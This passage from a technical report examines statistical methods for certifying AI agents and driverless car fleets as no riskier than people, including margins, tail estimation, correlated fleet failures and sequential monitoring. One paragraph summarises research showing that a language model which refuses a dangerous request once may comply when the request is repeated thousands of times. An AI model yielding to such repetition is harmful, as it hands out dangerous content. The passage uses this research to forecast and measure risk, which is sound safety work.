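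An alarm test needs a correction for multiple testing, because a false positive at any threshold triggers the alarm. If an agent had the same risk as people, four independent tests at the 5% level would give a false alarm 19% of the time. The simplest correction is to test each of the four thresholds at the 1.25% level. Bootstrapping the largest standardised gap between the agent and people loses less statistical power, because it accounts for the correlation between results at different thresholds.

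For common harms, approximate tests can be too cautious. Davidson and Duclos ran simulations in which the curves touched at a level with half of all outcomes below it. With 128 observations from one distribution and 91 from the other, a t-test meant to be wrong 5% of the time was wrong only 2.1% of the time. Their bootstrap reweights the data just enough to make the curves touch at one level, then draws new samples from the reweighted data. Its error rate was 4.9% with samples of the same size. Catastrophes are far rarer than the outcomes below the level tested, so for severe harms a regulator should use the exact probabilities of the counts, as in the table.

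The 5% limit applies to one attempt. A developer who submitted the same failing agent for 14 independent tests would have a 51% chance of passing at least one. Regulators should therefore register every test before it starts and count abandoned tests as failures.

### Tolerance margins

Agent A meets the first-order rule but is almost impossible to certify, because its catastrophe rate equals the human rate and the test is designed to pass such agents at most 5% of the time. A larger test does not raise that limit. In effect, a legal standard of "no riskier" requires agents to be measurably safer than humans at every threshold.

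A regulator who wants agents like A to pass has to allow a margin. With a margin of δ, the agent must show that its rate at each threshold is below (1 + δ) times the human rate. If r is the agent's true rate per task and L is the limit including the margin, the number of tasks needed for about an 80% chance of passing is

n ≈ [(1.645·√L + 0.84·√r) / (L − r)]².

Agent A's other rates are well below the human ones, so only the top threshold matters:

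| Margin | Limit on catastrophes per 100,000 | Tasks needed by agent A | Agent C's chance of passing the catastrophe limit with as many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6.6 million | close to 0 |
| 20% | 12 | 1.75 million | close to 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 325,000 | at most 5% |
| 100% | 20 | 100,000 | 27% |

Halving a margin in this range multiplies the number of tasks needed by between three and four. The largest margin requires the fewest tasks but is too generous, because agent C's true rate of 15 is under the limit and the agent would almost certainly pass with enough tasks. It is sensible to set the margin below the smallest excess that the rule is meant to catch. If fifteen catastrophes instead of ten are unacceptable, the margin should be below 50%.

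A margin is a decision about how much extra risk to accept, and the regulator should publish it as one. With a margin of 20%, the regulator can certify an agent that causes just under two more catastrophes per 100,000 tasks than people do. It could offset this extra risk by allowing a margin only for agents that are much safer at the lower thresholds, as agent A is. It could also start with a wide margin for a small deployment and narrow it as the record grows.

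### Uncertainty in the human baseline

So far the human rate has been known exactly. Suppose instead that it comes from a record of ten catastrophes in 100,000 human tasks, and that an agent has none in n tasks. If the two rates were equal, each catastrophe would have a probability of 100,000/(100,000 + n) of being in the human record, and all ten would be there with a probability of

[100,000/(100,000 + n)]¹⁰.

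This falls to 5% at about 35,000 tasks, so uncertainty in the baseline adds only about 5,000 tasks to the smallest useful test. The effect is larger when there is less human data. In the running example, careful people cause four catastrophes in 80,000 tasks. If their rate were known to be exactly 5 per 100,000, an agent would need to complete 60,000 tasks without a catastrophe to show that its rate is lower. With the actual record, it needs 89,000.

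Agent A's more serious problem is that the human record is too small. With a 50% margin, the test has to show that the agent's rate is less than one and a half times the human rate. Even if unlimited testing established agent A's rate as exactly 10, the human record would have to rule out a human rate as low as 6.7. That takes at least 12 catastrophes in 100,000 human tasks. If the true human rate is 10, the chance of seeing that many is only 30%, and more testing of the agent can't raise it. For an 80% chance of passing, people and the agent would each need to do about 750,000 tasks. A regulator may therefore get more from improving the human record than from demanding longer tests of the agent, and every developer can use the same good baseline.

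Missing records add another kind of uncertainty. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (Elias and Tabri, 2024) develops a certification test for surveys in which some people do not answer. The test computes the highest and lowest curves that the missing answers could produce. Applied to harms, it would certify an agent only if the agent's highest possible curve is below the lowest possible human curve throughout the chosen range.

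Elias and Tabri's example is Australian household income, where about 33% of the original sample did not respond and about 8% did not respond in the following year. With no assumptions about the missing households, the bounds were too wide to show whether poverty had fallen. Some moderate assumptions made them narrow enough to suggest that it had, so Elias and Tabri recommend reporting how the conclusion changes with the assumption.

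When harms are rare, missing data causes much more trouble in the agent's record than in the human one. Suppose that a third of human tasks have no recorded outcome, and that the rest show 10 catastrophes per 100,000 tasks. The lowest possible human rate is then 6.7 per 100,000, which makes the standard a third stricter but still usable. If a third of the agent's outcomes are missing, its highest possible rate is above 33,000 per 100,000, and it cannot be certified without strong assumptions about the missing outcomes. Developers should therefore have to record the outcome of every test task, but gaps in the human record are tolerable if the regulator assumes that the missing tasks were harmless.

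### Certifying second-order dominance

The second-order test has the same structure, with expected excess in place of the counts. Evaluators must show that the agent's E[(X − t)⁺] is below the human figure at every threshold t. The obvious statistic is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. Davidson's 2008 sequel, which has the same main title, *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, extends the bootstrap to this case and to samples that are correlated with each other. The reweighting then has no simple formula, but a computer usually finds it in fewer than ten steps.

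Davidson reports that the ordinary t-test is typically too cautious. But it can be much too lenient when catastrophes are rare. If agent C does 10,000 tasks, it has a 22% chance of causing no catastrophe. In that case, its record would contain perhaps ten harms of size 1 and two of size 10, so its average excess and the standard error would be tiny, and it would pass at every threshold. The t-test would wrongly certify agent C about 22% of the time instead of 5%, because the standard error reflects only the harms that happened to occur.

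A safer method builds the expected excess from the exceedance probabilities. In the running example,

E[(X − 100)⁺] = 900·P(X ≥ 1,000),

E[(X − 10)⁺] = 90·P(X ≥ 100) + 900·P(X ≥ 1,000),

and so on down the scale. The regulator calculates an upper confidence limit for each probability and inserts it in these formulas. With four probabilities, limits at 98.75% confidence all hold together at least 95% of the time. Suppose that agent B does 100,000 tasks and causes exactly the harms expected of it:

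| Threshold t | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expected excess | 17,000 | 15,750 | 13,500 | 9,000 |
| Agent B, observed | 6,600 | 5,670 | 2,700 | 0 |
| Agent B, upper limit | 12,330 | 11,330 | 7,980 | 3,940 |

Agent B passes comfortably, even though the upper limits allow for about four catastrophes that it did not cause. Under the combined rule recommended earlier, it must also show that it is safer than people at the 100 and 1,000 levels separately. With 100,000 tasks and a known baseline, it would pass the whole test about 93% of the time.

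Catastrophes are as hard to test for under second-order dominance as under first-order dominance. Only catastrophes exceed 100 on this scale, so the second-order condition at t = 100 is the same as the first-order condition at 1,000, and testing it takes the same 30,000 clean tasks. The weaker second-order rule does drop the requirement to beat people on frequent small harms, which agent B could not have met with any amount of data.

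### Dominance rankings of language models

In 2023, Nitsure and colleagues made early use of dominance tests in AI to rank models against each other, with no human baseline. For one comparison, they scored each model's answers to about 5,000 prompts by combining eight automatic measures of quality into a single score. They also compared how toxic the models' answers were.

For each pair of models, Nitsure and colleagues calculate a violation ratio like the one in almost dominance. For the first-order version, they square the gap between the two models at each quantile, add up the squares where the first model is worse, and divide by the sum of all the squares. They average each model's ratios against all the others, and the model with the lowest average ranks first. The second-order version uses running totals of the quantiles instead. They use a bootstrap to estimate how much the results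 vary by chance.

The model Flan-T5 was near the bottom of almost every dominance ranking but came sixth on mean win rate, a simpler measure that counts how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses. Nitsure and colleagues warn that win-rate rankings don't account for how a model fails.

Squaring the gaps would suit a rule about catastrophes, since it gives large gaps more weight. In the running example, it raises agent C's first-order violation against people from 42% to 92%, because C's worst tasks differ from the human ones by 900 units each. It lowers agent B's violation from 6% to below 0.1%. Squaring also makes the verdicts depend even more on the numbers assigned to harms, so it is useful only where those numbers are well established.

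A relative ranking cannot replace certification, because some model always comes first, even if all of them are more dangerous than people. Adding people to the ranking would not solve this, because with only two competitors the method amounts to allowing a violation of up to 50%. Nitsure and colleagues also describe a test with a fixed limit, which puts the burden of proof on the developer because its null hypothesis is that the violation exceeds the limit. However, the test's error rate relies on a large-sample approximation that assumes smooth, continuous scores, and harm data do not meet that condition when almost every task scores exactly zero.

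In 2024, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues replaced the single combined score with a joint comparison of several measures, and in 2026 the RAD method applied dominance to training language models. Arnold and colleagues list betting-style tests for almost dominance as an open problem. Such tests would help with agents like B, whose small violation at one level matters little to most evaluators but rules out a first-order certificate.

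## Rare, extreme and correlated harms

A certification test covers only the levels of harm that occur often enough to count. An agent can pass at all of them and still be riskier than people at every higher level. Suppose that the probability of a task causing harm of at least h is 0.01/h² for people and 0.001/h for an agent, for every h from 1 upward:

| Harm of at least | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
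|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, per million tasks | 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Agent, per million tasks | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The agent is ten times safer than the human baseline at h = 1. The curves cross at h = 10, where both probabilities are 1 in 10,000, and beyond that the agent is riskier by a factor that grows with h. In a test of 100,000 tasks, the agent would almost certainly earn a certificate of restricted dominance for harms from 1 to 5. It would have a 37% chance of causing no harm of 100 or more during the test.

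People's mean harm is 0.02 per task, but the agent's is infinite because the area under its curve grows without limit as the harm scale is extended. Real harms have some upper limit, and comparing averages can then hide a much greater risk of extreme harm. If no harm can exceed 1 million, the agent's mean is about 0.015, which is lower than the human mean, even though the agent is 100 times as likely as people to cause harm of at least 1,000. The agent still fails second-order dominance, because its expected excess over a threshold of 1 is 0.0138, compared with 0.01 for people.

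### Estimating the tail from smaller harms

Extreme-value theory estimates the probability of events larger than any on record. The usual method takes all harms above a high threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how far harms typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible harm. If ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially, and if ξ is positive, it falls more slowly, like a power of h. In the example, ξ is 0.5 for people and 1 for the agent, and any tail with ξ of 1 or more has an infinite mean.

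An agent whose ξ is positive and larger than the human one will eventually have the higher curve, however far below the human curve it starts. Comparing shapes can therefore reveal a failure of dominance before any catastrophe happens. With k harms above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. The table shows typical 95% intervals for the rate of harms of at least 1,000 per million tasks, from large-sample formulas that are only rough for the smaller test:

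| Tasks done by each | Humans (true rate 0.01) | Agent (true rate 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00001 to 7 | 0.001 to 900 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 to 0.08 | 0.1 to 9 |

With 100,000 tasks each, the intervals don't overlap, so the analyst can tell that the agent is riskier at a level of harm it reaches only once in a million tasks. With 10,000 tasks, the agent has caused only about ten harms, and its interval is too wide to be useful.

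All of this assumes that the fitted curve holds far above the data, which it won't if the largest harms have a different cause from the smaller ones. A software agent's small harms might come from typing errors and its catastrophes from mistaking a live database for a test copy, and no amount of data on typing errors would reveal that it confuses databases. A heavy fitted tail is therefore a good reason to refuse an agent or investigate it further, but a light one is a weak reason to approve it. Analysts should also report results for several thresholds, since a lower threshold supplies more data but makes the approximation less accurate.

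Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply extreme-value theory to language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone repeats the request thousands of times, so each request has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. They measure this probability for a few hundred requests, fit a line to the ten highest values after a logarithmic transformation, and extend the line to larger numbers of requests. For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of requests have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast shrinks it by another third each time the share of requests becomes ten times smaller. The worst request in 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

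In tests on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, forecasts from 900 requests predicted the worst of 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did. They also forecast how often a model produces a harmful answer, which is a poor guide to how much harm follows. The method can't be applied to the human baseline, because nobody can put the same request to a person thousands of times and get independent answers.

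### The 275-million-mile calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. It used the same method that gave about 30,000 tasks for the smallest useful certification test. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. The paper concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) had already reported a similar estimate of 300 million miles without a fatal crash, at 99% confidence.

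The mileage is now achievable. Waymo reports that its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In March, it said the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so the total probably passed 275 million in early July and 350 million before December.

A fleet that has driven that distance passes the test only if nobody died. Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and it says on its website that the fleet hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. One death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and two deaths to 578 million. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. The national death rate is also the wrong baseline for a fleet that drives in a few cities, mostly on surface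 streets.

Stronger claims take much longer to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer, which would take 54 years at 4 million miles a week. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection hardly affects the 11-billion figure, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths in that distance, but it matters for much safer fleets. For a fleet with 90% fewer deaths, the same method gives 70 million miles, which cannot be right if even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

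A researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* makes the more basic objection that the calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose an assessor sees a 90% chance that a car has a tenth of the human death rate and a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 50 million miles without a death, the probability of the higher rate falls below 4%. If the assessor had given the two rates equal chances at the start, it would still be 26%. Prior evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but a regulator should not let the developer choose the starting probability.

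Some crashes are also worse than a single death. If crashes that kill ten people were 100 times as rare as deaths, a fleet would need to drive 27.5 billion miles without one to show that it causes them no more often than people do. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurance institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but a result like that cannot show whether the cars also cause fewer of the most severe crashes.

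### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so engineers use them as a substitute. A standard measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses does not give the probability of a crash. To estimate that probability, analysts fit a tail distribution to the shortest times and extend it to zero, the point of collision.

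Small errors in the shape parameter ξ can greatly change the predicted number of crashes. Suppose a junction has 1,000 conflicts a year with less than a second to collision, and the fitted scale is 0.2 seconds. The formula above predicts about three crashes a year if ξ is −0.05, one if it is −0.1, and none if it is −0.2. With 100 observed conflicts, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09, which is too large to distinguish these cases.

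The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) offers some evidence for this. It compares crash rates predicted from simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds with police records from 2021 to 2023. When a machine-learning model drove the simulated cars, tail fits to the near misses predicted crash rates in line with the real ones. With a standard rule-based model, the fits gave no meaningful predictions. This is not a very strict test, because a junction with three crashes in three years could have a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 a year.

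Other evidence is less favourable. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used near misses recorded by the sensors on Waymo's cars and found that some of the severe ones fell outside the model's confidence intervals. The model's fit matters most for these near misses because they are closest to a crash. Goodall describes another difficulty, from a study of human driving in which sensors could not distinguish near crashes from some safe manoeuvres, such as approaching a queue at speed and then moving into an empty turning lane. Researchers had to check video of drivers' faces for signs of alarm to tell the two apart.

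An automated car's near misses may not indicate the same crash risk as a person's. A car with very fast reactions could safely leave smaller gaps, while a car that cannot recognise an overturned lorry might crash into one without ever having had a near miss with one. Regulators should therefore not apply the human ratio of crashes to near misses to an agent until they have checked it against the agent's own crashes. Even with a correct ratio, analysts could estimate only the number of crashes and would still need a model of their severity.

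### Reconstructed crashes and simulation

Engineers can also reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers and replace one of the drivers with the automated car. Waymo reports that in reconstructions of crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is direct evidence about severe harm, but it depends on the accuracy of the reconstruction and on how the other driver would have reacted to a different car.

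The main limitation of testing an agent on reconstructed human crashes is that they include none of the situations that people handle easily and the agent does not. If an agent avoided 90% of human fatal crashes but caused new kinds at 95% of the human fatal crash rate, it would have 5% more fatal crashes overall, but the reconstructions would show only the 90% improvement.

Simulation can include situations that have not yet led to a crash. By October 2020, Waymo's cars had driven only 74,000 miles without a driver, too few to expect even one injury at the rate of human drivers. Waymo's case for release relied partly on scenario tests and on simulations of what its cars would have done if the safety driver had not taken over.

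Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary traffic, so an efficient simulation deliberately includes too many of them and corrects for this afterwards. If the simulator draws scenario i with probability g_i, and it really occurs with probability f_i, then

P(X ≥ h) ≈ (1/N) × Σ (f_i/g_i) over the simulated tasks with harm of at least h,

where N is the number of simulated tasks. Suppose all of an agent's catastrophes happen in one kind of task, which makes up 0.1% of its work, and that it fails in 5% of those. Its true rate is 5 catastrophes per 100,000 tasks. Simulating 2,000 tasks of the dangerous kind would produce about 100 catastrophes and estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.5. With ordinary sampling, the same precision would take about two million tasks.

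The estimate is accurate only if the weights f_i are. If the dangerous kind really makes up 0.3% of tasks, the agent causes 15 catastrophes per 100,000 tasks, more than the ten that people cause in the running example. More simulation would not correct an error in the weights, so analysts have to measure how often dangerous situations occur in the real world. If they leave a situation out of the simulator, they are assuming it never happens.

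The simulated catastrophes must also resemble real ones. Liu and colleagues found that the number of crashes in their machine-learning model's simulations predicted real crash rates poorly, although near misses in the same simulations predicted them well. They had expected this, because even the largest driving datasets used to train such models contain very few crashes. Simulation is therefore better evidence about how an agent gets into danger than about how often it then crashes.

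### Limits on what an agent can do

Hard limits on an agent's powers reduce the need to estimate the tail. A developer might fit a speed limiter, refuse an agent permission to delete data, or have the bank block payments above £1,000. In the crossing-curves example, capping the agent's harm at 10 would give it first-order dominance, because its curve is no higher than the human one up to that level and would be zero beyond it. With a cap of up to about 27, the agent would still have second-order dominance. Neither result depends on the shape of the tail beyond the cap.

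The argument assumes that the limit works in every situation, including when the agent behaves worst, and that it limits the harm itself. The first assumption is easier to test when the limit is outside the agent's control. An engineer can check that a bank rejects large payments without knowing anything about the agent that requests them. The second assumption is harder to test because a limit on an action may not limit the harm it causes. A speed limit reduces the energy of a crash but does not cap the number of people in the vehicle's path, and an agent that can spend only £1,000 might spend it on something dangerous. A developer should have to show how each limit on an action limits harm.

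A limit on each task or vehicle also does not limit the total. An agent limited to £1,000 per payment can still spend £1 million by making 1,000 payments. Driverless cars commonly stop when something goes wrong, which usually does little harm if only one car stops but can be hazardous if a whole fleet stops at once. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. AP reported that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic, though nobody was hurt.

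### When failures happen together

Take 1,000 people who each fail with probability 0.001 a day, independently of one another, and 1,000 copies of an agent with a shared fault that strikes all of them at once with probability 0.0005 a day. Each copy is half as likely to fail as a person, so the agent has first-order dominance on any given day's work. The fleet's expected number of failures also falls by half, from 1 a day to 0.5. But the totals have very different distributions:

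| Failures in one day | At least 1 | At least 3 | At least 7 | At least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 63% | 8% | 0.008% | practically 0 |
| Agent | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The agent has 100 or more failures on one day in 2,000, which would practically never happen with people. Its curve is higher than the human one from seven failures upward. The fleet also fails second-order dominance, because its expected number of failures beyond the first is about 0.5 a day, compared with 0.37 for people.

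Both first-order and second-order dominance for each unit carry over to total harm if the agents' outcomes are independent of one another and so are the people's. First-order dominance carries over because each agent's outcome can be paired with a human outcome at least as harmful, and adding up the pairs keeps the order. It also carries over without independence if the agents' failures are linked in exactly the same way as the people's.

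That last result does not hold for second-order dominance. Suppose half of all days are wet, and one worker causes a harm of 2 on wet days while another causes a harm of 2 on dry days. Their total is 2 every day. An agent that causes a harm of 1 every day has second-order dominance over the first worker. If it replaces that worker, the average total is still 2, but the total falls to 1 on wet days and rises to 3 on dry days.

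Correlation also makes the agent's record much less informative than it looks. In its first year, the fleet of 1,000 copies has an 83% chance of no failures, while people would have about 365. Because the copies share any fault, a year without failures amounts to only 365 independent trials, one for each day. An analyst who counted 365,000 would be far too confident that the agent is safe. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a shared fault is below 0.001 a day, the fleet would have to run for 2,995 days, or just over eight years, without a failure. The 275-million-mile calculation has the same weakness, because it treats every mile as a separate trial even when all the cars run the same software.

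The robotaxi malfunction in Wuhan may have come from a fault the vehicles shared. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure" and that the cause was still under investigation. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) described the disruption as fleet-wide.

Failures can also coincide without a fault in any car. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, they make about 100 requests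 an hour, well within the capacity of staff who can answer 300. If a blackout makes every car ask once an hour, 700 requests go unanswered in the first hour.

### A rule for the whole fleet

Per-mile rules miss these events, so a dominance rule for large fleets needs a second comparison that uses a day of the fleet's work as the unit of exposure. Write S for the total harm that the fleet causes in one city in one day, and T for the total harm that people would cause if they did the same work on that day. The first-order version is

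P(S ≥ s) ≤ P(T ≥ s) for every s,

and the second-order version compares expected excess in the same way. The human total has to come from real days, because human failures are correlated too. Ice and power cuts affect all drivers, and a baseline that treated people as independent would be unfairly strict.

The total should include harms that no single car causes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake or fire, and puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, and that treating each car as independent may make them hard to clear. Harm from a blocked road therefore grows faster than the number of stopped cars. A crash-based measure would have recorded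 almost none of this harm in Wuhan or San Francisco, so a regulator should also count blocked roads and delayed ambulances.

Since a fleet produces only 365 days of data a year, a regulator cannot wait for the record to show that mass failures are rare enough. It can require developers to cause them in simulation or on closed tracks, for instance by cutting the mobile network, corrupting a map update or overloading the remote staff. After the San Francisco blackout, Koopman similarly said that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Such tests can show how many cars a shared failure would stop and how quickly the operator could move them, but not how often one will occur.

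A regulator can also limit how many copies depend on the same software or service. If the 1,000 agents ran ten independent versions, each with the same probability of a fault, the expected number of failures would stay at 0.5 a day. Days with at least 100 failures would become ten times as common, at about one in 200, but days with at least 200 would fall to about one in 89,000. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lose 1,000 cars at once than to lose 100 on ten separate days. The versions' faults must also be independent, and ten versions that relied on the same mobile network would still fail together when it went down.

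## Monitoring after release and after updates

After release, a regulator gets far more data than any pre-release test can supply, and will want to check it often. Most alarm tests are designed for a single look at a sample of fixed size. Suppose people cause 10 catastrophes per 100,000 tasks, and an agent with the same rate does 30,000 tasks a quarter. At the end of each quarter, the regulator applies a 5% alarm test to all the data so far, so the alarm sounds if the total has reached 7 catastrophes after the first quarter, 11 after the second, 15 after the third or 19 after the fourth. Each check alone has less than a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is about 9%, and it rises to certainty if the checks never stop.

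Developers at Netflix used to re-run fixed-sample tests on new software to try to catch faults early, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022). This "peeking" can produce so many false alarms that developers stop trusting the test.

### A betting test that allows constant checking

The alarm test of Arnold and colleagues remains valid however often anyone looks. The tester starts with a notional £1 and pairs each agent task with a human task. At every harm level h, the tester bets that the agent's task will reach h and the human's will not. For harms, the fund after t rounds is

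E_t = S_1 × S_2 × … × S_t, where S_t = 1 + Σ_h w(h) · λ(h) · D_t(h).

D_t(h) is 1 if only the agent's task reaches harm level h, −1 if only the human's does, and 0 otherwise. The weights w(h) add up to 1 and divide the fund among the levels. The tester stakes a fraction λ(h) of level h's share. The alarm sounds when the fund reaches £20.

Take the four harm sizes of the running example, with equal weights and half of each share staked. Most rounds involve no harm and leave the fund unchanged, so the table shows five that do:

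| Round | Agent's harm | Human's harm | Bets won | Bets lost | Multiplier | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1, 10, 100 | none | 1.375 | £1.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | none | 1, 10 | 0.75 | £1.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | none | none | 1 | £1.03 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0 | all four | none | 1.5 | £1.55 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 100, 1,000 | none | 1.25 | £1.93 |

In round 1, three quarters of the fund grows by half and the other quarter stays the same, so the multiplier is (1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1)/4 = 1.375. Six more rounds like the fourth would take the fund past £20.

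If the agent is no riskier than people, none of these bets has an expected profit. A result Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that the fund has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, a tester who stopped at £20 would finish with more than £1 on average, which is impossible without a profitable bet.

The tester may change the stakes and weights between rounds but must fix them before seeing the next result. Arnold and colleagues set each stake from the results so far. For example, if the agent alone reached a level in 15 past pairs and the human alone reached it in 10, the stake is (15 − 10)/(15 + 10), or 20%. They cap stakes just below 100% so that one bad round cannot empty the fund. They also move money towards the levels where the agent's record looks worst.

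### How quickly the alarm sounds

Arnold and colleagues compared their betting test with three classical tests on simulated data, checking the results continuously. When the two distributions were identical, the classical tests' false-alarm rates soon passed 5% and kept rising, while the betting test's rate stayed below 5%. When the distributions differed over a fifth of the scale, the betting test needed 116.7 observations on average to detect the difference. The best classical test, the subsampling method of Linton, Maasoumi and Whang, needed 126.0, even though its uncontrolled false-alarm rate gave it an advantage.

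Other sequential methods also allow continuous checking, but most needed far more observations: between about 390 and 3,800 in a comparison where the betting test needed about 110. The betting test's advantage depends on the data. When the distributions differed across almost the whole scale, a method from 1968 took 29.0 observations, and the two versions of the betting test took 30.2 and 19.1.

Rare harms take far longer to detect, because most pairs provide no information. With the best possible stakes, all placed on catastrophes, an agent with ten times the human catastrophe rate would set off the alarm after about 7,000 pairs. Agent C, which causes fifteen catastrophes for every ten that people cause, would take about 600,000 pairs.

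Agent B would trigger a first-order alarm after about 54,000 pairs, because its excess of smaller harms is much easier to detect than C's excess of catastrophes. A regulator who uses a first-order alarm at every level would therefore be alerted to B, which causes no catastrophes, eleven times sooner than to C, which causes too many. The combined rule recommended earlier avoids this problem by requiring second-order dominance, plus first-order dominance only for harms of size 100 or more.

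For the second-order part, the tester replaces D_t(h) with the difference between the two excesses over a threshold t, divided by b − t, where b is the largest possible harm. A larger b slows detection. With b at 1,000, the bet at t = 100 detects agent C after about 600,000 pairs, but with b at one million it takes about 67 million, because each catastrophe changes the fund by less than a tenth of a percent. The tester should set b to the lowest limit on harm that the developer can justify and handle anything larger under a separate rule.

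### What the test assumes

The basic version assumes that pairs are independent of one another and that both harm distributions stay the same. The two tasks within a pair may be related, for example by taking place in the same weather. Arnold and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds when conditions change, if in every round the agent is no riskier than the human given everything that has happened so far. An agent that is safer than people in summer and more dangerous in winter can therefore trigger the alarm even if it matches them over the year. The rule should specify whether the agent must pass in every season.

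Each human task should come from the same conditions as the agent task paired with it. Otherwise the fund may grow simply because the agent does harder work. Where pairing is impractical, the tester can compare a day's tasks together by replacing D_t(h) with the share of agent tasks that reach h minus the share of human tasks that do. This also limits the effect of a fault shared by many copies of an agent. If all 1,000 copies fail on the same day, that day can at most double the fund, whereas counting 1,000 separate rounds would trigger the alarm because of a single fault.

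If people no longer do the work, the tester can bet against a fixed human rate. For agent C, the fund would grow by half after each catastrophe and shrink by about 0.005% after each task without one. Raising the alarm would then take about 277,000 tasks, less than half as many as with pairs, because the human results no longer add noise. But this assumes the human rate is known. A tester who instead used the top of the human confidence interval would never raise an alarm about agent C.

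### Staged release

Netflix runs canary tests, in which a small, randomly chosen group of users gets each new version of its software while a control group keeps the existing one. One measure is the delay between pressing play and the start of a film, and the null hypothesis is that the new version's delays have first-order dominance over the old one's. Lindon and colleagues chose dominance because very long delays can become more common without changing the average. In one trial, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped films from playing. The previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

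A staged release of an agent could use random assignment, simultaneous comparison and an automatic alarm. Random assignment matters most because it gives both groups being compared the same mix of tasks, so no one has to reweight the record afterwards.

Netflix's rule for ending a successful trial is impractical for rare harms. The trial ends once the data show that, at every level, the new version's curve is worse than the old one's by less than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of five per 100,000, half the human catastrophe rate, the test would require about 14 billion tasks in each group even if the data were checked only once. It also relies on confidence bands that were among the slower methods in Arnold and colleagues' comparison.

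Comparing each version only with its predecessor can miss a gradual rise in harm. Ten updates that each raise the rate of harm by 5% raise it by 63% in total, and each increase may be too small to detect. During a staged release, developers should therefore compare the new version of an agent with people as well as with the old version.

Some checks can come before the canary test. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a "shadow mode", in which the new system records what it would have done while the existing one stays in control. It also advises developers to test monitoring and rollback (returning to an earlier version) before full release. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared checked and unchecked upgrades of AI agents with physical bodies, such as robots. Checks that included shadow mode cut unsafe activations from 60% to zero. Agents with checked upgrades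 completed 67.4% of their tasks, compared with 72.9% for those with unchecked upgrades, but the difference may be due to chance.

### Whether old evidence covers a new version

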